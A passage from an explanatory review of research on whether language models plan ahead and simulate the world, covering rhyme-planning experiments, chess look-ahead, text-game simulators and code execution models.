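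Earlier work could not distinguish between these. In one test, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gave the six-billion-parameter language model GPT-J the text "Madison Square Garden is located in". The researchers then copied the last word's activations at a single layer into a run on an unrelated prompt. If the model then wrote "New York City", those activations must have carried information about more than the word "New".

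The best version of this method replaced the unrelated prompt with one trained to bring out such information. It predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based on word-pair counts. It worked best on activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read from the last layer.

These figures probably overstate how much one token's activations contain. The model received the correct next token, so it could predict "York" partly from "New". Linear probes given only the activations were right about a quarter of the time at the layer where the trained prompt did best. The test also included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even without these problems, the Madison Square Garden example would fit the breadcrumbs explanation, because a model that predicts "New" for the right reason already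 represents New York.

Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations by changing how networks learn. Let θ_i stand for the network's weights as it uses them at token i, and ℓ_j for its error at token j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

the sum, over all i ≤ j, of ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j greater than i reward the network for computing something at one token that reduces its error at a later one. "Myopic" training leaves those terms out. A network trained this way can still use whatever earlier tokens contain, but training doesn't reward it for preparing anything for later tokens.

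They first built an artificial task that requires preparation. Each token contains a random number x. The network usually has to return that number, but sometimes it has to return the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. This is easy for a two-layer network if it calculates each sine as the number arrives. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Ordinary networks learned to prepare even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time and about nine in ten of the sines would never be used.

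On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. These are the prediction errors of networks with the design of GPT-2, 124 million parameters and three kinds of training:

| Network | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit of context was available without any preparation. Preparation also made the network only slightly worse at the current token. Wu and colleagues trained another network to minimize only its error on the next token, using the ordinary network's activations for everything earlier, and its error was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

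Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt the performance of larger models more, so larger models seem to prepare more. But the texts in these experiments were only 64 tokens long, and even the largest model is small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much the leading models of 2026 prepare.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports further evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. Linear functions that predicted tokens up to five places ahead relied more on features directly useful for the next token than on features that training had shaped for later tokens.

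These results are averages over ordinary text, in which few words need preparation, so they would hardly change if a model prepared only for the end of a rhyming line or the punchline of a joke. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), how far ahead a model's computation carries information depends on the task. The computation before the first output was informative mainly about the next few tokens in networks that wrote strings from an artificial grammar, but it remained informative about much later tokens in networks that wrote paths through a graph.

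### A rhyme before the line begins

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

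Researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable word or idea. They then calculated which features contributed to Claude writing "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

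Because the second network is only an approximation, the researchers tested this account by editing Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit" instead. They also added features for "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. One poem begins with the moon's "gentle light", and without the edit Claude's second line ended in "night". With "green" added, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word.

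The edit to the carrot poem worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, setting up a comparison with a rabbit. So the planned word influenced both the ending and the words leading up to it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or Claude does not always plan.

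### Attempts to repeat the result

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict standard for planning, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. In a simple case that meets this standard, features for "accountant" cause a model to write "an" instead of "a" before the noun. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

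*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested both parts of this standard on Qwen-3 models. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the second line's rhyme and the words leading up to it. To test whether those words led toward the new rhyme, the researchers gave them to an unedited model, which finished the line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words before the ending therefore did not steer the line very strongly toward the new rhyme.

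In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more accurately in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The other models may have worked out the rhyme when they needed it, from the last word of the first line, which was still in the text. Models seem to do something similar with boxes, mostly working out what a box contains once a question names it.

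*What's the plan?* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. In many different models, adding a vector to the activations could change the rhyme or the answer to a question. The conclusions may differ partly because the tests did. Adding a strong signal for a rhyme shows that the signal can affect later words, but not that the model normally gets its rhyme from those activations. Replacing the activations, as Ma and Rui did, tests more directly whether it does.

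The open-model results support a limited version of the original finding. Information about a rhyme is commonly available before the line begins, but models differ in whether they use it and whether they choose the earlier words to suit the rhyme.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) presents a more general method for reading such content. The method, called the "Jacobian lens", finds words that the current activations tend to make the model say, immediately or later.

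For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the final activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts, which removes much of what is peculiar to any one text. The result is a matrix J. For activations h, the lens gives

softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. The researchers can also exchange two words in the activations, for example by replacing the amount of "spider" with the amount of "ant", and leave everything else unchanged.

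The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This is a clear example of a planned word affecting an earlier one, which was the weak point in the Qwen-3 models. It is only one couplet, though. The researchers also made the replacement at every token, so the result does not show where the model stores the plan.

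The lens also shows intermediate results that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

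The researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, so the model was evidently using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

In a calculation with several steps, intermediate results appeared in the order the calculation requires. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with the model's depth scaled to 100), and 49 only near the end. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token, regardless of what the model represented earlier. Pal and colleagues and Shai and colleagues had also found that information about the further future is clearer before the final layer.

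However, a word can appear in the lens without being a plan or a prediction. When the model had read only the first few items in a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 had already appeared in the lens. The model was probably representing the category, since it could not have predicted which animals would follow. The exchange experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of planning than the lens readings alone.

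The lens can also miss a model's preparation for what comes next. When Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the line at about the right place. The lens showed no numbers for the line's length, and swapping in higher numbers did not move the break. But when the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer. The model must have been tracking the length in a form that the lens does not capture. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

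### Looking ahead in chess

Planning ahead in chess requires more than choosing a later word, because the opponent also moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Unlike Karvonen's networks, this one receives the position directly. The study used puzzles with a single best line of play whose first move is hard to find without considering the moves that follow.

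When Jenner and colleagues replaced a chess network's activations at individual squares, the squares where later moves in a puzzle's solution would land had unusually large effects on the network's first move. Suppose the solution is a check, a forced capture by the opponent and then a mating move to h4. A network that relied only on the look of the position would have little reason to treat h4 as special when choosing the check.

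They also looked at how information passes between squares. In some attention heads, a single connection between two squares mattered far more than the others. Removing that connection greatly reduced the odds the network gave the correct move. These interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult tactical positions, though they don't reveal the algorithm. The researchers also didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines, as a conventional chess program does when it searches.

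Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several possible sequences of moves. How much it does either depends heavily on the current position.

The network may find a good move by looking ahead and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network finds partway through its layers and then abandons. The paper concluded that general preferences about good moves, learned in training, can override the result of look-ahead. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network failed to look ahead, just as an illegal turn was poor evidence that the taxi network had a bad map.

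Jenner and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to language models. Looking ahead may be unusually useful in chess because one overlooked reply can lose the game, whereas a language model that chooses an awkward word can usually still finish the sentence.

### Planning words and predicting events

A model's prediction of an event can turn out to be wrong in a way that its plan for a rhyme cannot. If Claude represents "rabbit" at the line break and then ends the line with "rabbit", it has helped produce the outcome it represented. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the network's predictions have no effect on the digits that the process generates. Chess combines the two, since Leela selects its own later moves but not its opponent's replies.

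A language model's representation of a later word could serve as a prediction or as a plan. People wrote almost all the verse in the model's training data, so a model that anticipates "rabbit" while reading a poem is predicting what the poet will write. When the model writes the poem itself, that prediction can act as a plan. Finding a feature for a later word does not, on its own, show whether the model is predicting or planning.

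Evidence that a model represents upcoming words does not show that it predicts events in the situation the text describes. Suppose Mary leaves her ball on a dark staircase and her father comes down for a glass of water. The model might represent that he is likely to trip, or it might represent the word "trip" only because stories that mention a ball on the stairs tend to use it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could probe for the danger while the text describes something else, such as the kitchen clock, and check whether the probe stops detecting it if Mary has picked up the ball. They could also edit the model's representation of the ball's position and see whether its prediction about the father changes.

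The experiments on rhymes did not test this, because a rhyme does not depend on such a chain of cause and effect. To test predictions about events, researchers can give a model a state and an action, then compare its answer with an outcome the model does not influence.

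## Language models as simulators: predicting what an act will do

A language model can predict the next state from a written description of the current state and an action, like M, the predictive network in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent. "World model" here means a model of how actions change the state. A game engine or another program supplies the true outcome to compare with the prediction.

Suppose a text game has a pot of water at 20 °C on a stove, and its rules say that a stove that is on heats whatever stands on it by 10 degrees per turn. The player turns on the stove and then looks around:

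| Moment | Stove | Water |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | off | 20 °C |
| "Turn on stove": direct effect | on | 20 °C |
| "Turn on stove": end of the turn | on | 30 °C |
| "Look": direct effect | on | 30 °C |
| "Look": end of the turn | on | 40 °C |

Neither command mentions the water. Looking around has no effect itself, but the water still gets hotter, and if a simulator missed this every turn, its water would never boil.

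### GPT-4 as a game engine

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, measured how well GPT-4 handles both kinds of change. They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 text games, each about a common-sense or scientific idea, and tested GPT-4 on a sample of 2,954. It received the full state as a list of objects and their properties, along with the action and usually the rules, and had to write out the next state. They divided each transition into two steps:

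s′ = F_act(c, s_t, a_t)

s_{t+1} = F_env(c, s′)

Here c is the description of the game and its rules, s_t is the state, a_t is the action, and s′ is the state after the action's direct effects. These are GPT-4's best scores across different ways of writing the rules and the answers:

| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changed | When nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the act | 77.1% | 90.2% |
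| Changes caused by the environment | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The score for both together is higher than the score for the environment alone because in many turns only the act changes anything. When GPT-4 had to predict both, it often failed to update properties that it got right when predicting only the environment. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or specialised knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings.

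Without written rules, the best score fell from 77.1% to 70.8% for direct effects and from 49.7% to 24.4% for changes in the environment. GPT-4 had learned from ordinary text what turning on a stove does, but it could not have learned how many degrees a particular game adds per turn. Even with the rules, GPT-4 got about half of the environmental changes wrong. On a sample from five of the games that were hardest for GPT-4, four of the researchers averaged 80% and GPT-4 scored 49%.

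Some newer models still predict environmental changes poorly. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with the results of an exact engine, counting a change as correct only if the model named both the property and its new value. When predicting changes that happen by themselves, with no feedback along the way, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had F1 scores of 0.32 to 0.40 (where 1 is perfect). They scored only 0.14 to 0.16 when predicting what would happen under a proposed plan. The test has just six scenarios, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026.

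In a companion test, eight models had to update a world's state as a story unfolded. All eight were weakest at getting causes right. For example, a model might record that a gate is open but not that the courier gave the guard the card that opens it.

### Training on transitions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained language models specifically to simulate five environments: household chores (ALFWorld), laboratory experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), a shopping website (WebShop) and requests to software tools (StableToolBench). They measured the simulators' accuracy over one step and over many, and how it changed with more data, larger models and unfamiliar situations. They also tested whether the simulators helped an agent.

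For the first four environments, GPT-4o played 40,000 to 70,000 games each, including many that it lost. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B then learned to predict the environment's reply to every act. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
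| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The table overstates how much better the trained model predicts transitions, because training also taught it each game's phrasing. In one TextWorld game, the player examines a wooden door. The game's response is "it is what it is, a wooden door", but the trained model wrote that the door looked well-built. This counts as an error even though the state is the same. A model given three examples or none is even less likely to produce the exact words.

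Some replies also depend on facts that can't be inferred from knowing how actions change the state. In response to a request for the codes of Japanese banks, the trained model returned a neatly formatted list of invented banks with codes such as 12345678.

The ALFWorld and SciWorld results are more informative. In both, the simulator received a description of the initial state that the player could not see, including what was in closed cabinets. To answer correctly later, it had to combine that description with everything the player had moved since. In ALFWorld, agents also succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real game when the layouts or room types were new, so the simulator had not simply memorised particular rooms.

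Accuracy in the three games levelled off after about 20,000 recorded games, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was almost as good as one with 7 billion. In WebShop, accuracy took about 70,000 recordings to level off, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. Larger models also helped more in these two.

Later work has extended this approach to other environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model on seven kinds of environment, whose observations include the output of a computer terminal. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) compares such training with leaving the model unchanged and putting the five most similar recorded transitions in its prompt.

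### Errors over twenty steps

If a simulator gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n steps in a row right is pⁿ. An accuracy of 99% per step gives 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, over 20 steps. The last column of this table shows what happened when agents played whole games inside the trained Qwen simulator:

| Environment | Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Measured consistency ratio |
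|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 97.4% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 75.4% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 0.9% | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues calculated the consistency ratio by replaying the agents' actions from the simulator in the real environment, then dividing the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they acted there directly. GPT-4's per-step accuracy of 59.9% in 2024 would give it a 0.004% chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly.

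The TextWorld row shows that the formula is a poor guide to usefulness. Most phrasing errors do no harm, and neither does a misplaced spoon if the task is to find a key. The ratio can also overstate how useful a simulator is. In the TextWorld game that Li and colleagues print, the instructions list almost every step the player must take, so an agent could win by following them whatever the simulator replied. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that exact-match scores do not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. Even one wrong word in a reply, such as "unlocked" for "locked", could ruin a plan.

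WebShop's low ratio came mostly from its search results, which the simulator had to invent. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often took actions unlike those in the training games, had a ratio of only 0.16 on WebShop. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the training games came from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone.

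The formula can also be too optimistic, because a simulator's errors become part of its later input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this problem in many kinds of predictive model. If a simulator misses one turn of heating, every later temperature will be 10 degrees too low, even if it never makes another mistake. An unusual state can also make further mistakes more likely.

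*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) measured how simulators' predictions get worse over many steps. For simulators that write token by token, the share of predictions that passed a check of the state fell from 96.1% in the first five steps to 89.4% after step 25. For a design that can fill in text in any order, it fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) has the model write out the whole series of states in one pass instead of calling it again for each step, but mistakes in earlier states can still affect later ones.

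### Gains for agents

On WebShop, buying a product ends the game, so a wrong purchase is final. Li and colleagues had agents use the simulator to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and carry on shopping if it predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%.

GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking pushes the agent into unfamiliar behaviour. Another possible cause is that an agent with fifty tries is more likely to find a product that the simulator wrongly approves, much as the controller in Doom learned to exploit M's errors.

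Li and colleagues also used simulation as a warm start. An agent first learned to predict the environment's responses in 1,000 recorded games, then learned to imitate good play, and finally trained by reinforcement learning. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they report a 15% gain on SciWorld over an agent that skipped the first stage. That agent got no other training in its place, so part of the gain may come from the extra training data.

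### Programs as worlds

Computer programs suit this kind of training because a machine can record their exact state after every line. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters that learned from records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each record alternates between the line to run and the values of the variables. For a function that adds 1 to its input, the record might start with x = 3, followed by the line "y = x + 1", the new value y = 4 and the return value 4.

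On a standard test of short functions, the model predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states and 88.0% of the final outputs exactly. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined its failures. One set of tests applied several functions in a row to a piece of text, such as reversing it and then adding a prefix. The model got individual functions right 95.3% of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 79% of five-function chains right. It got 25% right. With numbers, lists and other kinds of data, it made no errors in chains of five, though there were only ten tests of each kind.

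Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but the tokens for "a-.-.b" do not include it, so the model can fail to find those characters there. Each function can change how the text divides into tokens, which makes the next function harder to apply.

Rahmani also gave the model long lists of commands that rearrange the values of five variables, the same problem as shuffling five cups. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands. In most failures, the model applied its commands correctly but wrote down the wrong next command, although the right one was in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 steps, an error rate of less than 0.1% per step. The model was much better at computing transitions than at keeping its place in the list. It also had the previous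 state written out at each step, as a model with a chain of thought does.

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes a successor that can jump ahead to a later line or run a program backwards. Running backwards means inferring an earlier state from a later one, and often several earlier states are possible. For example, after the line "x = 0" runs, the value of x doesn't show what it was before.

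### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

A simulator needs some knowledge of what can happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this knowledge in the activations of language models that had no special training in simulation. They used groups of sentences about commonplace, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events, such as cooling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday.

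For each pair of categories, the researchers subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of its partner, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in activation space. In a new pair of sentences, the one whose activations lie further along this direction should belong to the first category. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, this method could distinguish even unlikely from impossible events with about 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

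The directions also worked on sentences from other studies, generally at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. A model can give "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" a higher probability than the same sentence with "traveler", because "microscope" fits with "scientific research", even though a microscope can't fund anything. The directions were reliable on such pairs, which the probabilities systematically got wrong.

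Lepori and colleagues then used three of these directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
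| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The activations match people's judgements much better, and they are intermediate for the event that divided people.

The directions became reliable on new sentences in models with at least 2 billion parameters. Size may not be the only cause, because four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The distinctions appeared in a consistent order, both during training and from layer to layer. The models first separated nonsense from everything else, and last separated unlikely events from impossible ones, a distinction young children also have trouble with.

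Evidence that the models use these directions is preliminary. Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" included "spoon". After the researchers added the direction for impossible events, the most likely continuations included "new song" and "video game". But random edits of the same size might also have produced strange text, and the researchers compared their edits only with an unedited model.

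A simulator must recognise that fire cannot cool a drink and also predict that the drink will get hotter. The sentences in this study also have no context. Taking a mug from a cabinet is common, but impossible if someone has just emptied the cabinet. Researchers could test whether a model's activations for "She takes a mug from the cabinet" move towards "impossible" when someone removes the last mug in an earlier sentence. That would connect general knowledge about events with the state of a particular situation.

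### What good simulation shows

*From Word to World* concludes that its simulators maintain a coherent internal state, but its experiments measure only the simulators' output. The ALFWorld results show that the trained model can compute the effects of acts in rooms it has not seen. It could produce perfect replies either by updating a record of the room after each act or by searching the earlier text when it needs an object's location, as Tang and colleagues found with boxes. The results don't show which method it uses.

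A probe for the location of an object the player moved several turns ago could help settle this, if neither the latest command nor the reply mentions the object. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines probes with behavioural tests in models trained on plans. Some models were trained only on lists of valid actions, so they would have to infer the states in between, as Othello-GPT infers the board.

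Ordinary text is an incomplete record of what acts do, because writers leave out results that readers can infer and seldom mention acts that fail. Recorded games include both the obvious results and the failed acts. In ALFWorld, the command "take pillow 1" does nothing because the game expects "take pillow 1 from bed 1", and the trained simulator reproduced this failure. Zhu likewise regards records of interaction as a way to improve on what a model learns about consequences from general text.

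Meta's researchers measured what such records add by training several models with 8 billion parameters on different data. Records of running programs, which train a model to predict what each line does, raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. The success rate at fixing bugs in real software barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. It rose to 22.1% only when the researchers added records of agents editing and running code.
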